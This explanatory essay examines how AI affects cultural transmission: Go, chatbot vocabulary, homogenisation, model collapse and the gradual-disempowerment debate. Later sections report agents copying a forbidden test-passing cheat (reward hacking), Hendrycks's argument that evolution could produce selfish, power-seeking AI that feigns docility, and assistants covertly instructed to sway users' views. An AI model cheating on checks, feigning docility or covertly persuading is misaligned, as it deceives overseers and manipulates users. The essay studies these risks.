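3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points

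A program that learned by trial and error found this strategy after about five minutes of training.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three first-generation players were machines. All later players were human. Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and repeated that player's moves on four networks. They then solved new networks, and the next generation could learn from their solutions. Players knew that some of their predecessors might be machines, but not which ones.

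Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the best strategy unaided, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose to copy a machine. Nine of the 15 mixed populations kept the strategy to the end, and the other six lost it. Players who learned directly from the first generation scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in human-only populations. Three generations later, the advantage was still 229 points. In each generation, between 30% and 50% of the people in mixed populations could describe the strategy in writing, which means many of them understood what they were copying.

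The researchers had to tune the task to get this result. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help and couldn't learn very long ones even when they saw them. Nobody knows how many real machine discoveries fall between these extremes. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists, but it hasn't yet given them a new intuition for how proteins fold.

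In an earlier experiment, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*) passed solutions to a similar puzzle along 1,600 chains of eight players. In half of the chains, the second player was a program that would accept early losses. The next person did better as a result, but the gain soon disappeared because people copied solutions with large early losses less faithfully.

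Players in the 2022 experiment could also see their predecessor's score, so visible scores alone can't explain why the strategy lasted in 2025. The more important difference may be that players in 2022 couldn't choose whom to copy. In the 2025 study's simulation, the benefit of adding machines vanished when learners copied someone at random. This fits Henrich's model of Tasmania, in which skills survive because learners pick out the best person. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The 2022 program was designed to play no better than a human, and people had only 15 seconds to enter their moves.

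These results don't carry over easily to values and norms, because nobody can look up the average score of a belief about honesty or the death penalty. People have to rely on prestige, on what the majority thinks or on how convincing a belief sounds, and these are poor guides to whether the belief is good for them. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect people to keep a machine's good ideas about how to live and discard its bad ones.

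### Human Go after AlphaGo

Go is the best-documented case outside the laboratory, and its games have clear winners and losers. The quality of professional players' decisions barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. Players copied the program, but Brinkmann and colleagues report that they also began to play moves unlike AlphaGo's or those of earlier humans. Another Go program rated the decisions, so part of the rise may just mean that people now play more as programs do. That is probably still an improvement, since these programs reliably beat the best humans.

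The effect on openings was smaller. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. Openings changed unusually fast around 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Young professionals had already produced a burst of new openings in the early 1930s. Brinkmann and colleagues note that some recent changes in openings look less "alien" against this longer history.

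Beheim's measure compares each period with the one before it, so its return to normal means that players were changing their openings more slowly, not that they had gone back to the old ones. The diversity of openings was at its lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately once strong programs arrived.

Even in Go, where games have clear winners and losers, players don't always choose moves by their results. One reply in a popular opening had a respectable win rate in the early 1990s, but it disappeared from professional play soon after Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticized it in 1996. If prestige can outweigh win rates in Go, it probably matters more where there is no record of results.

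### Words that people pick up from chatbots

Language is closer to norms in this respect, because no score shows which word is best. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, revised July 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched spontaneous speech for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. Unscripted speech is better evidence of adoption than essays are, because people can paste a chatbot's words into an essay without adopting them.

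The researchers analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for spontaneous talk. They estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed a similar path before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the evidence was strong for only 13 of them.

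Other evidence from speech is weaker. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a moderate shift towards some words that AI overuses, but no significant rise in "delve". It also notes that some of these words may already have been spreading, in which case chatbots amplified a trend that people had started.

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For things in the pictures, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each person. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

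This is good evidence that chatbots can change people's word choices, at least for a few minutes. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, but a single model can have this influence on hundreds of millions of people.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in a general sample. Speakers may have started to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI writing, though OpenAI's newer models also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common, perhaps because fewer people associate them with AI.

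Word choice is very different from values, but there are signs that AI can affect opinions just as quietly. In *AI与人*, the Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly instructed a writing assistant to favour or oppose social media. The assistant changed what people wrote, and a survey weeks later still found an effect on their views.

### Whether AI makes people's work more alike

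If everyone learns from the same few models, a population could also lose the variety that what Henrich calls the collective brain depends on. One reason to expect this loss, according to Farrell and colleagues, is that models are most accurate about whatever is most common in their training data.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts, but their best-known figure, a 21 to 50% fall in the variance of writing complexity, comes from a much smaller experiment. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 2,000 Reddit stories and research abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning hardly changed, but the texts became more alike in complexity under most combinations of model and instruction. Rewriting also made it harder for software to infer an author's age, politics or personality, and shifted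 the software's guesses towards older, male and Democratic authors. All three models are now old, and real users can ask for a particular style or edit the output.

The larger collection shows that, outside the experiment, writing complexity became more uniform in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts after ChatGPT's release. Changes in AI use predicted later changes in variety on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news. The abstracts had already been growing more alike before ChatGPT. AI probably contributed to the trend, but these data can't show how much.

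*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and also found a small but statistically significant loss of diversity when people created things with AI. The loss was larger in tasks that left less room for different answers. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts the effect at about a third of a standard deviation. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out that many experiments allow little back-and-forth between person and model, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary use.

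A group's work can become less varied even as each member's work improves. 刘 describes a comparison of 22 models with 102 people, in which the models' ideas were individually more original but more similar to one another. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in stories that passed through stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. Stories made entirely by AI were more creative but less diverse than stories made entirely by people. When a person did the planning and AI did the rest, the stories were more diverse than the all-AI stories and just as creative. Having a person make the final revisions also added diversity but somewhat reduced creativity. People can therefore reduce the loss of variety by supplying the initial idea themselves.

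Alberto Acerbi, an anthropologist who co-wrote *Machine culture*, has a more general reason to doubt that culture will become uniform. He compares AI with globalization, which has reduced the number of languages while new cultures have kept appearing on a smaller scale. People also like to be distinctive, and some now avoid words and phrases that sound like AI.

The fall of "delve" supports this argument, but people can avoid an AI habit only if they recognize it. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment, 97% of the participants didn't notice the chatbot's choice of words. Acerbi's own comparison also includes a lasting loss, since a new subculture doesn't bring back a dead language. Culture will probably stay varied in ways that people notice and care about, but less visible variety is more at risk.

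### What models keep and what they lose

Models also alter what they pass on. In 2023, Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had a language model retell stories in a chain, as in the game of telephone, and found that it favoured the same kinds of content as people. Brinkmann and colleagues list negative and threatening information among the content that models tend to favour. Such changes are transformation in the terms of Nettle's Price equation, so a story could become more alarming with each retelling even if no reader preferred alarming stories.

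The model in that experiment is now several generations old, and other differences between human and machine retelling may matter more today. In Li and colleagues' 2026 experiment, AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on the material they received, while people more often removed or transformed it. A chain of AI agents might therefore preserve a weak idea that a human editor would cut.

Another risk comes from training new models on the output of older ones. Rare variants can disappear in the process, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a phrase occurs in one text in 10,000, and a new model learns from 10,000 texts. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is

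(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If the phrase is missing from the model's training data, the model probably won't produce it, and neither will a successor trained only on its output. If people write 1,000 of the 10,000 texts in each generation, the phrase has about a 10% chance of returning each time. Real training sets are much larger, so the variants at risk are much rarer, but the reason to keep including human writing is the same.

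Yakura and colleagues warn that human language is no longer an independent safeguard against models losing variety, because people now pick up language patterns from the models. So far their evidence concerns a small set of words, and people have already dropped at least one of them, so human writing should still supply most of the variety that models lose.

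## Whether culture could turn against people once AI carries it

So far, people have always done part of the carrying. They copied AlphaGo's moves, picked up chatbots' words and wrote most of the text that models learned from. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what could happen to culture if it no longer needed people. Gradual disempowerment is their name for a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated seizure of power. They base the cultural part of the argument on Boyd and Richerson's theory, and its premises are roughly these:

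1. Cultural variants spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they benefit people.
2. Until now they have needed human hosts, so variants that ruined their hosts tended to disappear.
3. AI can replace people in making, spreading and selecting variants.
4. As this happens, the limit on harmful variants weakens.
5. AI also speeds up cultural change, which leaves people less time to learn which new ideas are dangerous.

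If all of this is true, culture could become far more harmful than it has ever been, even if nobody intends it. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, which they compare to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence within the states around them. Human culture could likewise flourish at the margins while AI systems produced most of what people read and watched.

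Harmful variants can spread even in Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's simplest model, so that premise is easy to accept. The premise about human hosts is more doubtful.

### Why ruinous ideas disappeared

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, illustrates the limit with a historical case in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856, during an epidemic of cattle disease in southern Africa, a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that dead ancestors would return with healthier herds and expel the British if the Xhosa first slaughtered their own animals and got rid of their grain. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today, and his explanation is that it destroyed the community that believed it.

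An idea that kills its believers quickly has little time to spread, just as a germ that kills quickly has little time to infect anyone else. Suppose each believer in some idea converts one person every five years and normally keeps the belief for ten. Each believer then converts two people, and the idea spreads. If the idea kills its believers after two years, each converts only 0.4 people on average, and the idea dies out.

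This limit doesn't apply when a virus jumps species. A virus that spreads mainly in one species can be extremely deadly to another, because its spread doesn't depend on the second species surviving. Kulveit argues that ideas spreading mainly among AI systems could harm people in the same way, because their spread wouldn't depend on people surviving. In the example above, if AI systems held the idea and kept presenting it to new people, the number of converts would no longer depend on how long the earlier ones lived.

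The Xhosa case supports this less well than it first seems to. As commenters on the essay pointed out, the Xhosa survived and now number more than nine million, so the prophecy didn't run out of possible believers. People probably stopped believing it because they could check its prediction, and the ancestors didn't come.

If harmful ideas mostly died with their hosts, AI removes that protection by providing other hosts. If people mostly abandoned such ideas after seeing the damage, the protection lasts as long as people can still see the damage and respond to it. One commenter notes that relying on people to notice the damage works badly for beliefs that spread across the whole world or do no immediate damage, and gives the example of AI successionism, the view that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs.

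Competition between groups may never have protected people much. Researchers dispute how strong it was even in prehistory, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call the protection imperfect. Another commenter observes that toxic immortality elixirs survived in China for centuries while handwashing caught on only recently, because an idea often affects survival too late to influence whether it spreads. The commenter also suggests that an idea's fate depended on its society's fate mainly when societies had little contact. If so, trade and printing weakened the protection long before AI. But weak protection can still exclude the very worst ideas, which are the ones that worry Kulveit most.

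### Whether ideas can live in AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues' main example of an idea suited to machines is Sydney. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and behaved like an emotionally volatile character, at times manipulative or hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and all this text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

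Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, says that the AI training loop, rather than humans, propagated the Sydney character. This is overstated, because users tried to bring the character out and journalists made it famous. AI companies also now usually adjust their models to suppress it. Kulveit's pizza example has the same weakness. In 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea from an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. In both cases, people and machines passed the material back and forth, and people still did much of the spreading.

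There is better evidence that AI systems can spread a bad practice by themselves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents running on one GPT-5.6 model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

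Marking a cheat as rejected didn't reliably stop agents from copying it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, about a third of the agents who saw one still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Warnings had much less effect once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents cheating despite being warned.

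However, the habit didn't last well. When agents moved on to another problem within the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. To last, a culture would have to survive such changes of task and agent. Training also seems to matter, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

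### Indifferent ideas and parasitic ones

Even if AI systems come to sustain a culture of their own, that culture wouldn't necessarily harm people. One commenter on Kulveit's essay objects that the argument proves too much, because most of the world's ideas can spread without Xhosa minds, yet world culture hasn't evolved to destroy the Xhosa. Another commenter says that selection would be indifferent to the Xhosa, because if their survival doesn't affect an idea's spread, killing them wouldn't help it spread.

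Indifference could still be dangerous if AI systems controlled the land and energy that people need, but this danger would come more from the economy than from culture. Kulveit thinks a more likely problem is ideas that persuade people to devote their resources to spreading them. Selection does favour some harm here, because an idea can spread further if its believers give up more for it. His examples include people giving resources to AIs as humanity's successors, plugging themselves into machines that provide constant pleasure, and making sacrifices for ideologies that claim to have solved morality.

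These ideas would still depend on people who have something to give, so an idea that impoverished everyone would lose what sustains it. This offers people only modest protection, since they could lose a great deal to such an idea before that point.

### Whether wealth would protect people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that culture has so far had to keep people productive and alive, and that losing this constraint is worrying, but he doubts that disempowerment follows. He argues that even if AI makes most culture, people will still decide what sells as long as they own most of the wealth. He also expects that people whom AI content exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who flourish. This copying of successful people is the success bias of dual inheritance theory, and Davidson expects it to keep culture tolerable.

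Kulveit replied that Davidson takes people's preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them. The Xhosa owned their cattle and killed them willingly, and Kulveit said they would have voted to do it. He also mentioned anonymous accounts on X whose owners have almost no money but, in his view, influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and that ideas that seriously damage someone's judgement tend to reduce that person's influence.

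Kulveit is right that money doesn't protect anyone from bad ideas. But Davidson's argument can hold even if some rich people choose badly, as long as there is enough variety for others to see who is doing better. It would fail if nearly everyone adopted the same idea or if the idea's harms took decades to appear.

A commenter on Davidson's post points out that the French court read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions, partly because nobody on its own side was as witty. AI could make wit easy to produce. Even if groups defending human interests paid for only 1% of what AI produced, their material might be about as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it if they found its message more appealing.

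Davidson also argues that the scenario needs misaligned AI, because people with truthful assistants would learn that they were heading for disaster. Kulveit says the scenario needs only AI that does what its developers want, which is a common meaning of "aligned". In Davidson's sketch of how that could happen, customers prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies sell those, and nobody hears the warning. He finds this story coherent but guesses that, if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

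Experiments can partly show how far AI can change people's preferences. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

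In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to cultural drift. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, that chatbot had moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The researchers point out that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) also sees no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over to the real world.

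These results are reassuring about chatbots that secretly promote a political view. They are less informative about changes in many beliefs over decades, or about people who willingly spend hours a day talking to an AI companion. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks. An experiment that short gives no reason to think the effect would keep adding up at the same rate, but if it did, it would reach about 2.2 standard deviations in ten years, which is an enormous change.

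### When the AI systems themselves evolve

In Kulveit's argument, ideas evolve and AI systems carry them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that the AI systems themselves will evolve. They differ from one another, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones, so they meet the same three conditions for evolution that recipes do. Natural selection tends to produce selfish organisms, and Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish, power-seeking AI in the same way. This could happen without any change in human culture.

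Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the three conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeders killed aggressive animals or stopped them from reproducing, and so produced obedient ones. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to release and which to drop, so Boudry and Friederich call these systems domesticated. They accept that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since breeders also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI weapons for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision would be a grave danger.

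A selfish AI that understood the selection process could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness that Hendrycks set out to explain. Their reply is effective against his evolutionary argument, but they admit that it does little to address the risk of AI becoming deceptive for some other reason.

They also think people can domesticate memes by examining their traditions instead of copying them mindlessly. This would also defend against Kulveit's scenario, provided people don't leave the examining to AI.

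In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, they want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralized human control.

Even deliberate selection can produce traits that nobody asked for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that had altered copies of profitable agents' instructions. When agents paid for each token (a small piece of text) but not for mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. The surviving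 agents had instructions to answer quickly without showing any reasoning. When agents paid fines for mistakes instead, accuracy rose to 94%.

The agents had no information about the payment rules, so none of them was scheming. A set of written instructions evolved, which puts the experiment between Hendrycks's argument and Kulveit's. Real customers would usually notice if nine answers in ten were wrong, so the result is most relevant to work that customers can't easily check.

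Selection doesn't always produce selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had LLM agents play a donation game over ten generations. The better-performing half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those on GPT-4o. Both models are long out of date, and the changes may have come from how agents rewrote their strategies rather than from selection.

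Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three newer models and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The users then tended to copy the choices of users who earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results depended heavily on the size of the groups in which the assistants played. Welfare here runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best:

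| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The public goods game shows why. Contributing costs a player 1 unit, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group. From that unit, the contributor gets back 2/4 = 0.5 in a group of four, but only 2/64 ≈ 0.03 in a group of 64. Free riders always do better than contributors in the same group. But if half of all players contribute, about one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of contributors, who earn more than most other players and attract imitators. The chance that a random group of 64 consists entirely of contributors is practically zero.

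Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, the process that Kulveit credits with restraining harmful culture. In their simulation, group selection stops working in large groups even though simulated people still do all the copying, so this protection can fail without AI replacing people. But the simulated people care only about earnings, and they can't negotiate, build reputations or punish free riders, which are methods human societies have long used to support cooperation.

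### Whose values count as human values

If culture shapes what people want, it also shapes the values by which they judge culture. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. Kulveit expects disempowerment to feel fine to the people living through it, because their culture will give them reasons to think it is good. But people whose culture had made real moral progress would also approve of the change, so their approval doesn't show which has happened.

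Sahoo calls this kind of loss self-concealing and proposes measuring human involvement instead. The index combines how much popular work people create, how many decisions about distribution they make, how much they interact with one another rather than with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. These measures are useful, but they don't show whether a culture is good for people, since even the harmful Xhosa prophecy was created entirely by people and spread from person to person.

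Kulveit and colleagues prefer to ask how a culture affects human welfare. That works for extreme cases, since mass starvation is a disaster under almost any system of values. It helps less with AI companions or a gradual loss of independence, because societies disagree about how much independence matters.

The choice of standard also depends on whose values AI developers start from. Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations, which have supplied most of the subjects for their experiments. Sahoo argues, without measuring it, that AI training data have a similar bias towards dominant groups. If so, an AI that faithfully reproduced the values in its data would bring foreign values to much of the world, and could cause cultural drift there even if its own values never changed.

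One commenter on Kulveit's essay wants AI to prevent drift altogether by preserving its original values, which should be easier for software than for people. The philosopher William MacAskill warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) of the opposite danger, that advanced AI could let whoever controls it lock in one set of values indefinitely. If the most powerful people of 1700 had been able to do this, they might have made slavery permanent. An AI that preserved today's values would protect people from harmful drift, but it would also preserve the flaws in those values, and most of the world would have had little say in which values were chosen.
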